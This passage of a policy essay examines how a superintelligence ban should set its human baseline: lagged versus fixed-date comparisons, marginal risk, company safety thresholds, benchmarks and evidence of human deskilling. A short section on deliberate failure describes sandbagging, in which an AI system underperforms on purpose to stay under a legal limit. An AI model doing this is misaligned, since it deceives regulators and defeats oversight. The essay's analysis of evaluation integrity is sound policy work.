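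A statute could instead allow only publicly available tools. This fits the argument for an assisted baseline, because a secret system in a laboratory does not help anyone outside defend themselves. But it also gives developers a reason to publish, since a developer whose system would fail the test could release a slightly weaker version first, wait for the baseline to rise, and then pass. If "public" means open-weight, nobody can reverse that release. Williams and colleagues describe a similar race to the bottom, in which companies relax their safety measures when a competitor has weaker ones, so the least responsible company sets the standard.

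The third repair is to allow only tools that are older than a set age, such as two years. A developer cannot change which tools existed two years ago, so releasing a new one just before the test has no effect on it. Whether the ban then applies to anything depends on the age chosen.

### A worked example

Suppose people without AI always score 100, the margin is 25 per cent, and the best new systems in five successive years score 90, 110, 135, 165 and 200. Suppose also that people with a tool get the higher of their own score and the tool's. The ban keeps illegal systems off the market, so they do not become tools. The table gives each system's threshold under three baselines.

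| Year | New system's score | Threshold: fixed, unassisted | Threshold: last year's system as a tool | Threshold: tools at least two years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 110 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 3 | 135 | 125 (illegal) | 137.5 | 125 (illegal) |
| 4 | 165 | 125 (illegal) | 168.75 | 137.5 (illegal) |
| 5 | 200 | 125 (illegal) | 206.25 | 137.5 (illegal) |

The fixed baseline prohibits the third system and everything after it. If people can use last year's system, the ban never applies, even though scores more than double in four years. The third system scores 135, but people using the second can score 110, which raises the threshold to 137.5. With a two-year lag, people taking the test in the third year have only the first system, which does worse than they do, so the threshold is still 125 and the third system is illegal.

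A rule that allowed only open-weight tools could have much the same effect as a one-year lag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using data from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the best open-weight models are about a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap widened or narrowed, the baseline's lag would change too.

The results depend on how well people use their tools. In the hotel-review experiment, people using the AI scored about 95 per cent of what the AI scored alone. If the same were true here, people with the second system would score about 104 instead of 110, and the threshold in the third year would be about 130. The third system, at 135, would then be illegal even with a one-year lag, though it would be legal if testers assumed that people use their tools perfectly instead of measuring how they perform.

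### A limit on speed

In the example, a longer lag makes the ban apply, but only because the systems improve quickly. Once AI tools outperform unassisted people, B is simply the score of the best tool from L years ago, where L is the lag. If systems improve by a steady fraction r each year, the newest one scores (1 + r)^L times as much as that tool. The ban applies if

(1 + r)^L > 1 + m

which is the same as

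r > (1 + m)^(1/L) − 1

Because the scores themselves cancel out, the rule treats a rise from 100 to 120 the same as a rise from 10,000 to 12,000. A lagged baseline therefore limits how fast AI may improve but not how capable it may become. The systems in the example improve by 21 to 23 per cent a year, which is below the 25 per cent that a one-year lag allows but well above the limit for a two-year lag.

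| Lag | Fastest lawful growth a year, with a 25% margin | Time for the highest lawful score to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 2 years | 11.8% | 6.2 years |
| 5 years | 4.6% | 15.5 years |
| 10 years | 2.3% | 31.1 years |

Developers who knew the rule could keep their systems just within its limit. With a two-year lag, they could release a system scoring 125 in the third year, then one a year scoring 137.5, 156, 172, 195 and 215. A system scoring 200, which the developers in the example reach in the fifth year, would become legal in the eighth year but stay illegal under the fixed baseline.

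The comparison works only if the statute measures the lag in calendar time. If it compared each system with the developer's previous one, the developer could release five systems in a year, each scoring 20 per cent higher than the last. Its scores would rise to about two and a half times their starting level without any release exceeding the 25 per cent margin.

A margin set in points would restrain growth more than one set as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. Similarly, a 25 per cent margin is 25 points when people score 100 but about 41 points when they score 165. If the margin were always 25 points, even a rule with a one-year lag would prohibit the fourth system, which scores 165 against a threshold of 160.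 Scores could still rise by 25 points every year without limit.

A lagged baseline limits how fast AI may advance, and whether that is enough depends on what people fear. If the danger is AI's advantage over people who use AI tools, the baseline addresses it directly, since no lawful system would be more than 25 per cent ahead of what people could achieve with tools from two years earlier. Banks, hospitals and regulators would have time to adapt. If some level of ability is dangerous whatever tools other people have, the baseline only delays the danger. The Sanders-Casar bill seems to reflect the second view, at least in part, because the alternative test in its definition covers any system capable of destroying humanity, regardless of what other tools exist.

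### How small steps add up

Researchers have discussed a version of this problem as marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases from successive releases can compound into a large increase in total risk, even if each one looks acceptable. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Chen and Alaga trace the problem to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline describes a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so each new model can seem safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable.

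The *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argue that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, and object especially to comparing each open-weight release with the one before. The highest lawful score could grow in a similar way under the lag rule. Ten successive increases of 25 per cent, each lawful with a one-year lag, would multiply it by more than nine.

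Risk can accumulate even if no model is more capable than the last. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, and note that a second such model could double the probability. If the chances were independent, the combined probability would be about 9.6 per cent for ten such models and about 39.5 per cent for fifty. A test that compared each model only with the others would show no change. Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" effect, because each decision seems reasonable in isolation and the total may go unnoticed.

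These arguments concern how risk could grow and do not establish how fast it has grown. Risk is also different from performance. If a system becomes 25 per cent better at finding software flaws, and defenders use it to repair them, total risk might fall. The accumulation argument is therefore strongest for dangers such as new diseases, where better tools give people little protection, and weakest where defenders benefit as much as attackers.

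Comparing a new system with existing ones is less worrying in other industries. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. This moving baseline becomes stricter as trains become safer. A ban on superintelligence that used AI-assisted people as its baseline would become more permissive as AI improved, because the baseline would measure ability instead of safety.

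In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, accepted that a moving comparison can lead to "risk creep", but worried that a static historical standard could hold back a careful company while less careful ones went ahead. That worry applies less to a statute than to a company's voluntary policy, since a national ban would bind domestic competitors equally, although competition from developers in other countries would remain.

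## Freezing the human reference at a set date

A fixed-date baseline sets a final limit on AI, whereas the lag rule only slows it down. In the first section's example, the threshold based on people of 2026 without AI is 66, and it would still be 66 in 2040, however much the tools on sale had improved. AI systems could not lawfully pass that threshold through a series of small improvements.

A fixed baseline would let developers know the limit before they started work. Training a large model takes months, and under a moving baseline a model designed to be lawful could exceed the limit because the threshold fell during training. Publishing the threshold a year ahead reduces that risk, but only for a year. A fixed score would also suit an international agreement, because countries that adopted it would have the same limit. If each country used its own moving baseline, the limits would diverge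 when people in one country lost skills faster or had better tools.

A fixed date also prevents most of the circularity that arises when people can use the system under test, because nobody in 2026 could have used a system built in 2030. The exception is a system already on sale on the reference date. If the law counted the best performer, an assisted baseline fixed on the day of enactment could permanently legalise every system on sale that day, whereas an unassisted baseline would not.

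The political argument for a fixed date is that people who want a higher threshold would need new legislation to get it. With a moving assisted baseline, the threshold rises every year if people's tools improve, so supporters of a strict ban need new legislation just to keep it where it was. Congress has been slow to act on the existing bills, and the side that needs an amendment could wait for years. That delay also makes mistakes hard to correct, including a threshold that is too high.

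A system's score can still change after the human score is frozen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous models, treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better supporting software may later raise the model's performance. A model that scored 64 in 2027 might score 68 in 2029 with new software and no further training. Its owner would have more certainty than under a moving baseline, but would still have to keep testing.

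### When defenders become stronger

A frozen baseline does not account for improvements in defence. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, all classed by Mozilla as high severity, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also sent the maintainers of Linux 304 critical findings, with proposed patches. A hacking system that could have broken into the unrepaired software may fail against the repaired version, but it would still rank the same against the people of 2021 or 2026.

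This is a drawback of a fixed date, though a larger one in computer security than in biology. A ban might remove the tools that defenders need. But a legislator can allow for stronger defences without changing the human baseline, by setting a separate test against real targets. One condition for the highest cyber rating that OpenAI considered for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The condition refers to neither human ability nor a date. As defenders repair their software, a model needs more ability to meet it, so the test permits more capable models.

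Because the Sanders-Casar definition joins its tests with "or," a danger test can only add to the systems that the human comparison already prohibits. It cannot exempt a system that defenders have learned to withstand. To exempt such a system, Congress would have to amend the threshold or require both superhuman scores and danger, which would make the ban much narrower.

### When the tasks age

Freezing the human reference also means relying on the tasks people did at the time. Suppose the basket includes preparing a tax return, and accountants took the test under 2026 rules. A system tested in 2035 might apply the 2035 rules and lose marks. In law, accounting and medicine, a tester can avoid this by supplying the old rules with the question, as long as the system follows them.

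Some tasks lose their significance altogether. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that Google's search engine has been better than any individual at recalling facts for at least a decade, and that Excel calculates complex financial equations instantly, yet nobody calls either a general intelligence. A basket of tasks chosen in 1990 might have weighted recall and arithmetic heavily. A statute that still used it would count domains in which ordinary software had long ago overtaken people, so the ban could apply too early.

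New kinds of work can make a fixed baseline too lenient. Hardly anyone in 2021 supervised a team of AI agents, so there is no human score for that task from that year. If testers leave such tasks out, a system could be far better than people at much of the work of 2040 and still be lawful. Changing the weights of old tasks, as statisticians do when they update price indexes, is a separate decision and cannot supply the missing scores. Because these gaps grow over time, a fixed date is easier to defend for ten years than for fifty.

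### Dated comparisons at OpenAI

AI companies already use dated baselines in their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 rates dangerous abilities as High, which requires strong safeguards before release, or Critical, which requires them during development too. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A tester would compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the search engines, textbooks and software of 2021. A model could therefore be rated High even if it helped novices no more than the chatbots of 2025 did.

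The 2021 date does not exclude AI entirely, because OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, an early language model, that year. The document is also less definite about the date elsewhere. It tracks a risk only if the harm "cannot currently be realized" with existing tools "(e.g., available as of 2021)" and without the most advanced AI. This wording leaves unclear whether the baseline is the present or 2021, and "e.g." makes the year only an example. A company can resolve such ambiguity at a meeting, but in a criminal statute defendants could exploit it.

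OpenAI chose a later date for AI that improves AI. It rates a model High if the model's effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with "those researchers' 2024 baseline". These researchers had OpenAI's own models in 2024, so this seems to be a fixed-date assisted baseline, although the framework does not list their tools. According to Fortune (2026), by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. This figure measures effort rather than useful output, so it does not show how much more the researchers achieved. But if OpenAI compared a new model with its 2026 researchers, who already have those agents, the model might seem to add little, whereas a comparison with 2024 also includes the gains from earlier models.

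A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a "generational" improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that the same improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024. At twice the 2024 pace, it would take ten weeks, still well short of the threshold.

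Fixing the year does not make such a comparison measurable. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defined a generational improvement, gave no way to decide whether two releases represent equal progress, and did not specify how long "several months" is. Two testers could agree on every fact about 2024 and still disagree about whether a model had met the threshold. The post argues that independent bodies should decide, because companies have a commercial interest in continuing. It notes that OpenAI's published test results for GPT-5.5 involved outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

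OpenAI can also replace its dates whenever it likes. The framework's first version, published in December 2023, had a broad category called model autonomy. The 2025 version gave self-improvement its own category, which contains the comparisons to 2024. In August 2026 the company announced another rewrite because the existing text no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still using the old ratings in November. The rewrite supports the objection that fixed standards age, but OpenAI can change its reference date without the legislative approval that amending a statute would require.

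### Progress compared with a past period

The third version of the AI developer Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, compared progress with a period instead of a single year. It set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Averaging over several years makes the reference less dependent on one unusually good or bad year, but it also hides any acceleration within the period.

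Readers thought the phrase could mean doubling either the rate at which AI's abilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. Only researcher productivity is a human baseline in the sense of a ban on superintelligence. The two measures can differ considerably. If researchers work twice as fast but spend most of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments, progress might be much less than twice as fast. A company that bought twice as many computers could also speed up its progress without making its researchers more productive.

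*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of improvement. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the filing, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, but a criminal court would need to know whether a particular system was over the limit on a particular day.

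The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a separate finding published that month by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This appears to compare the company's progress with what it would have achieved without AI, rather than with progress in 2018–2024. Estimating what would have happened without AI can separate AI's contribution from that of extra money and computers, which a comparison with the past cannot do. The advantage of a past baseline is that it actually occurred. Even so, a change can take time to recognise. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* recounts that Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had not always immediately identified large accelerations in its own work.

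### Comparisons with models already on the market

Besides its dated thresholds, OpenAI has rules that depend on what its competitors do. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have reached the same thresholds. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

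A model that gives novices much more help than the tools of 2021 remains rated High even if competitors release models that do the same. OpenAI uses a fixed reference to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide what precautions to take. A regulator that licensed AI systems could make the same distinction. An outright ban leaves less room for it, because whether a developer may build the system depends only on the definition. If a legislator put the comparison with competitors into that definition, one company's reckless release could make other companies' systems lawful.

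### Which date to choose

Any date is somewhat arbitrary, since people did not change overnight on 31 December 2021. Legislators accept the same arbitrariness when they set the end of a tax year. A more useful objection is that a drafter may choose a date because of which systems it permits. How much the drafter can gain from this depends mainly on whether the people in the human reference may use AI.

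With the invented scores from the first section, moving the reference date by three years changes the unassisted threshold by about 4 points and the assisted threshold by about 13. Real figures may differ, but the choice of date probably matters far more for an assisted baseline, because AI tools have been changing much faster than people's own abilities.

If the statute sets the date in 2021 or early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought language models into general use, testers can be fairly sure that people did their own work. But they cannot now give a new test to people as they were then, so the baseline would have to come from existing examinations and experiments designed for other purposes, which may cover only a few of the domains in the statute.

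The date of enactment reflects what Congress could observe when it voted, and a court would probably choose that date if it read the words as a fixed level. A government could also commission tests in advance. But with an assisted baseline, developers would have a reason to release their strongest systems while the bill was still before Congress, because those systems would count among the tools available at enactment. Delay in passing the bill would also weaken the ban, since better tools would raise the baseline.

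Naming a past year, such as 2024, avoids that race and lets drafters choose a year with good data. Drafters would still have to specify whether people could use the chatbots of 2024, which were good enough to affect results on many written tasks.

| Reference date | Main advantage | Main difficulty | Likely effect on systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, unassisted | People's own work is easy to identify | Testers must rely on old results | Strict: most likely to prohibit the leading systems |
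| 2024, unassisted | More tests designed to compare people with AI | Some people may have used AI secretly | Nearly as strict, if abilities changed little from 2021 |
| 2024, assisted | A known and closed list of tools | Results depend on how well people used them | Less strict: systems must outperform people with earlier chatbots |
| Enactment in 2027, unassisted | Governments can plan the tests | Recruits without AI habits are harder to find | Similar to 2024, unless people have lost skills |
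| Enactment in 2027, assisted | Reflects people's actual working conditions | Developers can release systems before the vote | Weak: systems already on sale may stay lawful |

An unassisted baseline fixed in 2024 seems the best compromise if the necessary scores exist. If they don't, a good measurement taken in 2027 would be more useful than sparse data from an ideal year.

### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

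AI surpassed a frozen human baseline on some written examinations years ago. Rein and colleagues (2023) published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant subject answered about 65 per cent correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34 per cent correctly, even with web access. The researchers told the people from other fields not to use AI assistants, so their score is an early example of a human baseline that deliberately excluded AI help.

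In September 2024 OpenAI reported that people with doctorates had scored 69.7 per cent on the hardest part of GPQA, and that o1 had scored 77.3 on a single attempt. A margin of 10 per cent would put the threshold at about 76.7, just below o1's score. By the end of 2025, Google and OpenAI were reporting scores above 90 per cent for their best models. The systems of late 2026 would therefore almost certainly count as exceeding people in this domain, whichever of the three unassisted dates a statute used.

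Harder exams do not always help, because many have no human score. The Michael Dukakis Institute lists results for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions written by specialists in many subjects. With tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 per cent, according to OpenAI's figures. There is no established score for a representative group of people on the whole exam. A typical person would probably do very badly, while a team with a specialist for every subject might do very well. Without a human baseline, these scores cannot show whether either model exceeds a legal threshold.

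Examinations also leave out much of what people do. Fletcher and Khan argue that benchmarks measure success at well-specified tasks, whereas human intelligence is often clearest when goals conflict, information is incomplete and the rules are ambiguous. No multiple-choice test covers the work of a hospital manager who has to close a ward while dealing with angry staff, uncertain forecasts and a budget that may change next week. Fletcher and Khan therefore treat matching people in one area, such as coding, as evidence only of a specialised ability.

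A measure based on time gets closer to real work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The post criticising OpenAI's threshold proposes stopping when this "time horizon" reaches two months, its rough estimate of how long a good researcher needs to write a paper without AI for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The "without AI" condition is essential. If AI made researchers twice as fast, the same paper would take them one month, and a limit of two assisted months would allow a system to do work that takes an unassisted person four months.

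Such a limit would be expensive to calibrate. Timing one person on each of 100 two-month tasks would take nearly 17 person-years of work, and timing three people on each would take 50 person-years. The measure also covers only the kinds of tasks that METR includes, which so far are mainly software and research.

Based on these results, a frozen unassisted baseline would already class the leading systems as superhuman in some academic domains. Nobody has compared them with people across a representative basket of tasks, so it is not known whether they exceed people in "most domains." The answer would also depend on how the statute divides human activity into domains.

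### Measuring a frozen baseline years later

Suppose Congress fixes the reference date in 2027 and a prosecutor needs to test a system in 2037. The simplest method is to give the system the questions that people answered in 2027 and compare the results. Besides the average score from 2027, the testers would need each person's answers, the time allowed, the tools available and how the organisers recruited them. If the tasks included essays or designs, graders in 2037 could mark the old human work together with the system's work, without knowing which was which. Otherwise a change in marking standards could look like a difference in ability.

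In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) proposes rules that a legislature could adapt. His scale has a lower and an upper reference point for each ability. He suggests using a well-tuned AI model for the lower point and, for instance, a team of human experts for the upper one. He would publish both and keep them fixed for a set period. Independent testers could repeat each evaluation from stored copies of the materials, using checksums to detect any changes.

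His formula would need one change for a ban. It converts a raw result r into a score of

(r − L) / (U − L)

where L is the lower reference point and U the upper one, and then caps the score at 1. If the AI model scores 40 and the experts score 80, a new system with a raw result of 70 gets 0.75. A system that matches the experts gets 1, and so does one with a raw result of 120. The scale therefore cannot register a margin above the experts, and a regulator would have to remove the cap. Chojecki demonstrates the scale with simulated data, so how well it would work on real systems is an open question.

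Each test also uses up some of the secret questions, because a developer who runs the system on its own computers could record them. The regulator could require tests to run on its own computers with no outside connection, or divide the questions into sealed sets and use one each year. Dividing them makes each result less precise. If a regulator split 3,000 right-or-wrong questions into ten sets of 300, a system whose true score was 66 would usually score between about 61 and 71 on one set, assuming that the questions are independent. On all 3,000, the range would be about 64 to 68. A statute with a narrow margin therefore needs a very large stock of questions, all of which people must answer around the reference date.

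For tasks that did not exist in 2027, testers could recruit people in 2037 and adjust their scores. Suppose the new recruits score 54 on old questions for which the people of 2027 scored 60, and 45 on a new task. If the loss is proportional, the people of 2027 would have scored about 50 on the new task (45 × 60/54). This adjustment lets a fixed baseline cover new work, but it is accurate only if people have lost the same proportion of every ability. They may have stopped writing by hand and become better at checking. It is therefore reasonable to fill a few gaps this way, but the method is poorly suited to building the whole baseline.

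### Leaked questions and deliberate failure

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. If someone posts test questions with their answers, a model may learn them during training and repeat them later, so its score reflects memory as well as ability. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the text may appear in a forum, a research paper or a copy of either. Changing a few numbers in a question can help reveal memorised answers, but not if the model has learned the whole method from a leaked solution.

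If the archived test questions leak, a model of modest ability that has memorised them might appear to exceed people in most domains. An inflated score helps the developer in commercial competition, but under a ban it could make the system illegal. The developer would then have good reason to demand new questions.

A developer whose system did exceed people would have an incentive to lower its score. If the developer knew the questions, it could train the system to get some of them wrong. A capable system might also underperform on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI is studying sandbagging and suggests either using test methods that overcome it or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true score. A criminal court might accept the first approach, but would find it harder to convict someone based on a score the system never achieved. Keeping the questions secret therefore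 makes it harder to fail selectively, as well as preventing accidental memorisation.

Leaks can also inflate people's scores on the old questions. If the 2027 questions are public by 2037, new recruits may have seen them or may look them up. Testers using the adjustment described above would then underestimate how much people's abilities had fallen.

### Finding people who work without AI

Telling recruits not to use AI does not ensure that they comply. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program that detected AI-written text. The sample was small and the task was one that chatbots do especially well, so the figure may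 not apply to other work. The experiment took place only a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

In a later experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of workers used language models when given no instructions about them. Asking workers not to use the models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. These measures are easy to apply and worth taking, but they leave too much AI use for a legal baseline.

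Even a minority of recruits who secretly use AI could change a system's legal status. Suppose two thirds of recruits work alone and score 60, while the rest cheat and score 90. The average is 70, and with a margin of 10 per cent the threshold is 77 instead of 66. A system scoring 75 would be lawful because of the cheating. Supervised test centres would prevent most of this, but they cost more and rule out tasks that take weeks.

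People may also refuse to take part, which supervision cannot solve. In 2025 METR ran a randomised experiment in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that when it continued the research with newer tools, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to join. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. It concluded that the results had become unreliable and changed the design.

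If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps them most, the remaining tasks will make them seem less dependent on it than they are. The people who agree to work without AI may also be unusual. Some will be enthusiasts for working by hand who have kept their skills, which would make the baseline too high. Others may join because they have few better-paid offers, which could make it too low. Higher pay would attract more people but could not restore skills they had already lost.

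Researchers often fail to record who the people in a baseline were. *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 115 studies that compared people with AI models and found that the methods were often neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of "superhuman" performance. Its checklist covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. For a statute, the most important entries would include how the researchers chose people, whether people and models had the same instructions and tools, and how uncertain the human score is.

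Poor records damage a fixed-date baseline more than a moving one. A researcher who doubts a moving baseline can test more people next year, but nobody can go back to 2024 to check whether the participants were using a chatbot. A legislature that wants to freeze the baseline at enactment should therefore pay for supervised tests on the whole task basket before the law takes effect, and store the answers along with the scores. A legislature that prefers 2021 or 2024 should first check that the surviving records cover enough domains to apply the definition.

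## Loss of skill among people who rely on AI

The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline matters only if human performance changes, and AI may reduce what its users can do alone. A doctor who leaves a task to AI may lose the skill to do it, a student who always has help may never acquire that skill, and a person who has it may not bother to use it while a tool does the work.

Losing a skill, never learning it and making less effort would affect a legal baseline differently. Losing a skill can lower scores within months, though practice may restore it. If younger people never learn a skill, the average falls slowly as they replace older people. Lack of effort may not lower an unassisted baseline, because recruits in a test centre have no tool to rely on and the organisers can pay them for correct answers.

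### Losing a skill once held

Aviation researchers studied this problem long before chatbots. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Skills fade at different rates, so how far a baseline drifts would depend on which tasks it includes.

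The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, and a change in season or patient mix could explain some of the difference.

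A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. Three of them found polyps less often at the end than at the start, and the other three found them more often. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after they stopped using it. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

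The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent. It also counted only larger polyps, and some critics think AI mainly helps doctors find tiny ones. The more important difference for a legal baseline is that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the tool. Anyone recruited for an unassisted test in 2031 will probably still be using AI in their other work, as the Polish doctors were.

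### Never acquiring the skill

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied pupils learning new material in mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers.

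KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later test taken without AI. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised alone. How well either group did with AI was therefore a poor measure of what they had learned. The experiment covered a few topics at one school and does not show whether the pupils caught up later.

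Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers wrote two features with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Some had an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. On a quiz taken straight afterwards without AI, those engineers averaged 50 per cent, while those who had worked without the assistant averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI users finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

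Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Four who delegated all the coding averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, nearly as much as the engineers without AI. But the engineers chose their own approaches, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been more capable or curious. Anthropic, which published a summary of the experiment, acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes after the work may not predict long-term skill.

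*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a computer tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. Schools also changed in other ways during that decade, partly because of the pandemic, so AI may not account for the whole decline.

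### Not using a skill that remains

People's scores can fall in a short experiment without any loss of knowledge. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online to solve fraction problems. Some could use GPT-5, which had the solutions ready. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent for the rest. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants who had AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers.

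A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, removed this problem by testing people beforehand. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the final problems and the others 77 per cent. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the others 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance, and wrong answers made up the rest of the gap. People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers did worst, at 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints scored 76 per cent.

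The AI group may have done worse because they tried less hard or missed the practice that the others got during the session. Ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to have made them forget fractions. Participants also earned the same amount however many problems they solved, and there was no penalty for skipping. A test centre that paid for correct answers might find a smaller gap, so testers would have to use the same payments every year to keep a moving baseline comparable.

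Some people stop checking only when AI is available. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes experiments in which people could withhold judgement on a question. They did so 35 per cent of the time without AI, but only 1 per cent of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful, but still far less careful than people without AI. The experimenters concluded that AI changes "willingness, not capacity". They had designed the questions to make the advice nearly always wrong, and people may behave differently with a tool that is usually right.

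A test taken without AI would miss this third problem, because supervisors who can find an AI's mistakes but no longer look for them would score as well as ever. A legislator who wants the human baseline to reflect control over AI would need to test people with the AI present and plant some errors for them to find.

In the study that popularised the term "cognitive debt", Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, on 54 people writing essays. *PAUSE* reports that people using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain networks and trouble recalling what they had written. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) adds that they stayed less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that last session. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*,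 Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise concerns about the small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistent reporting and reproducibility. Brain connectivity also doesn't measure how well someone writes, so the study is weak evidence that any baseline will fall.

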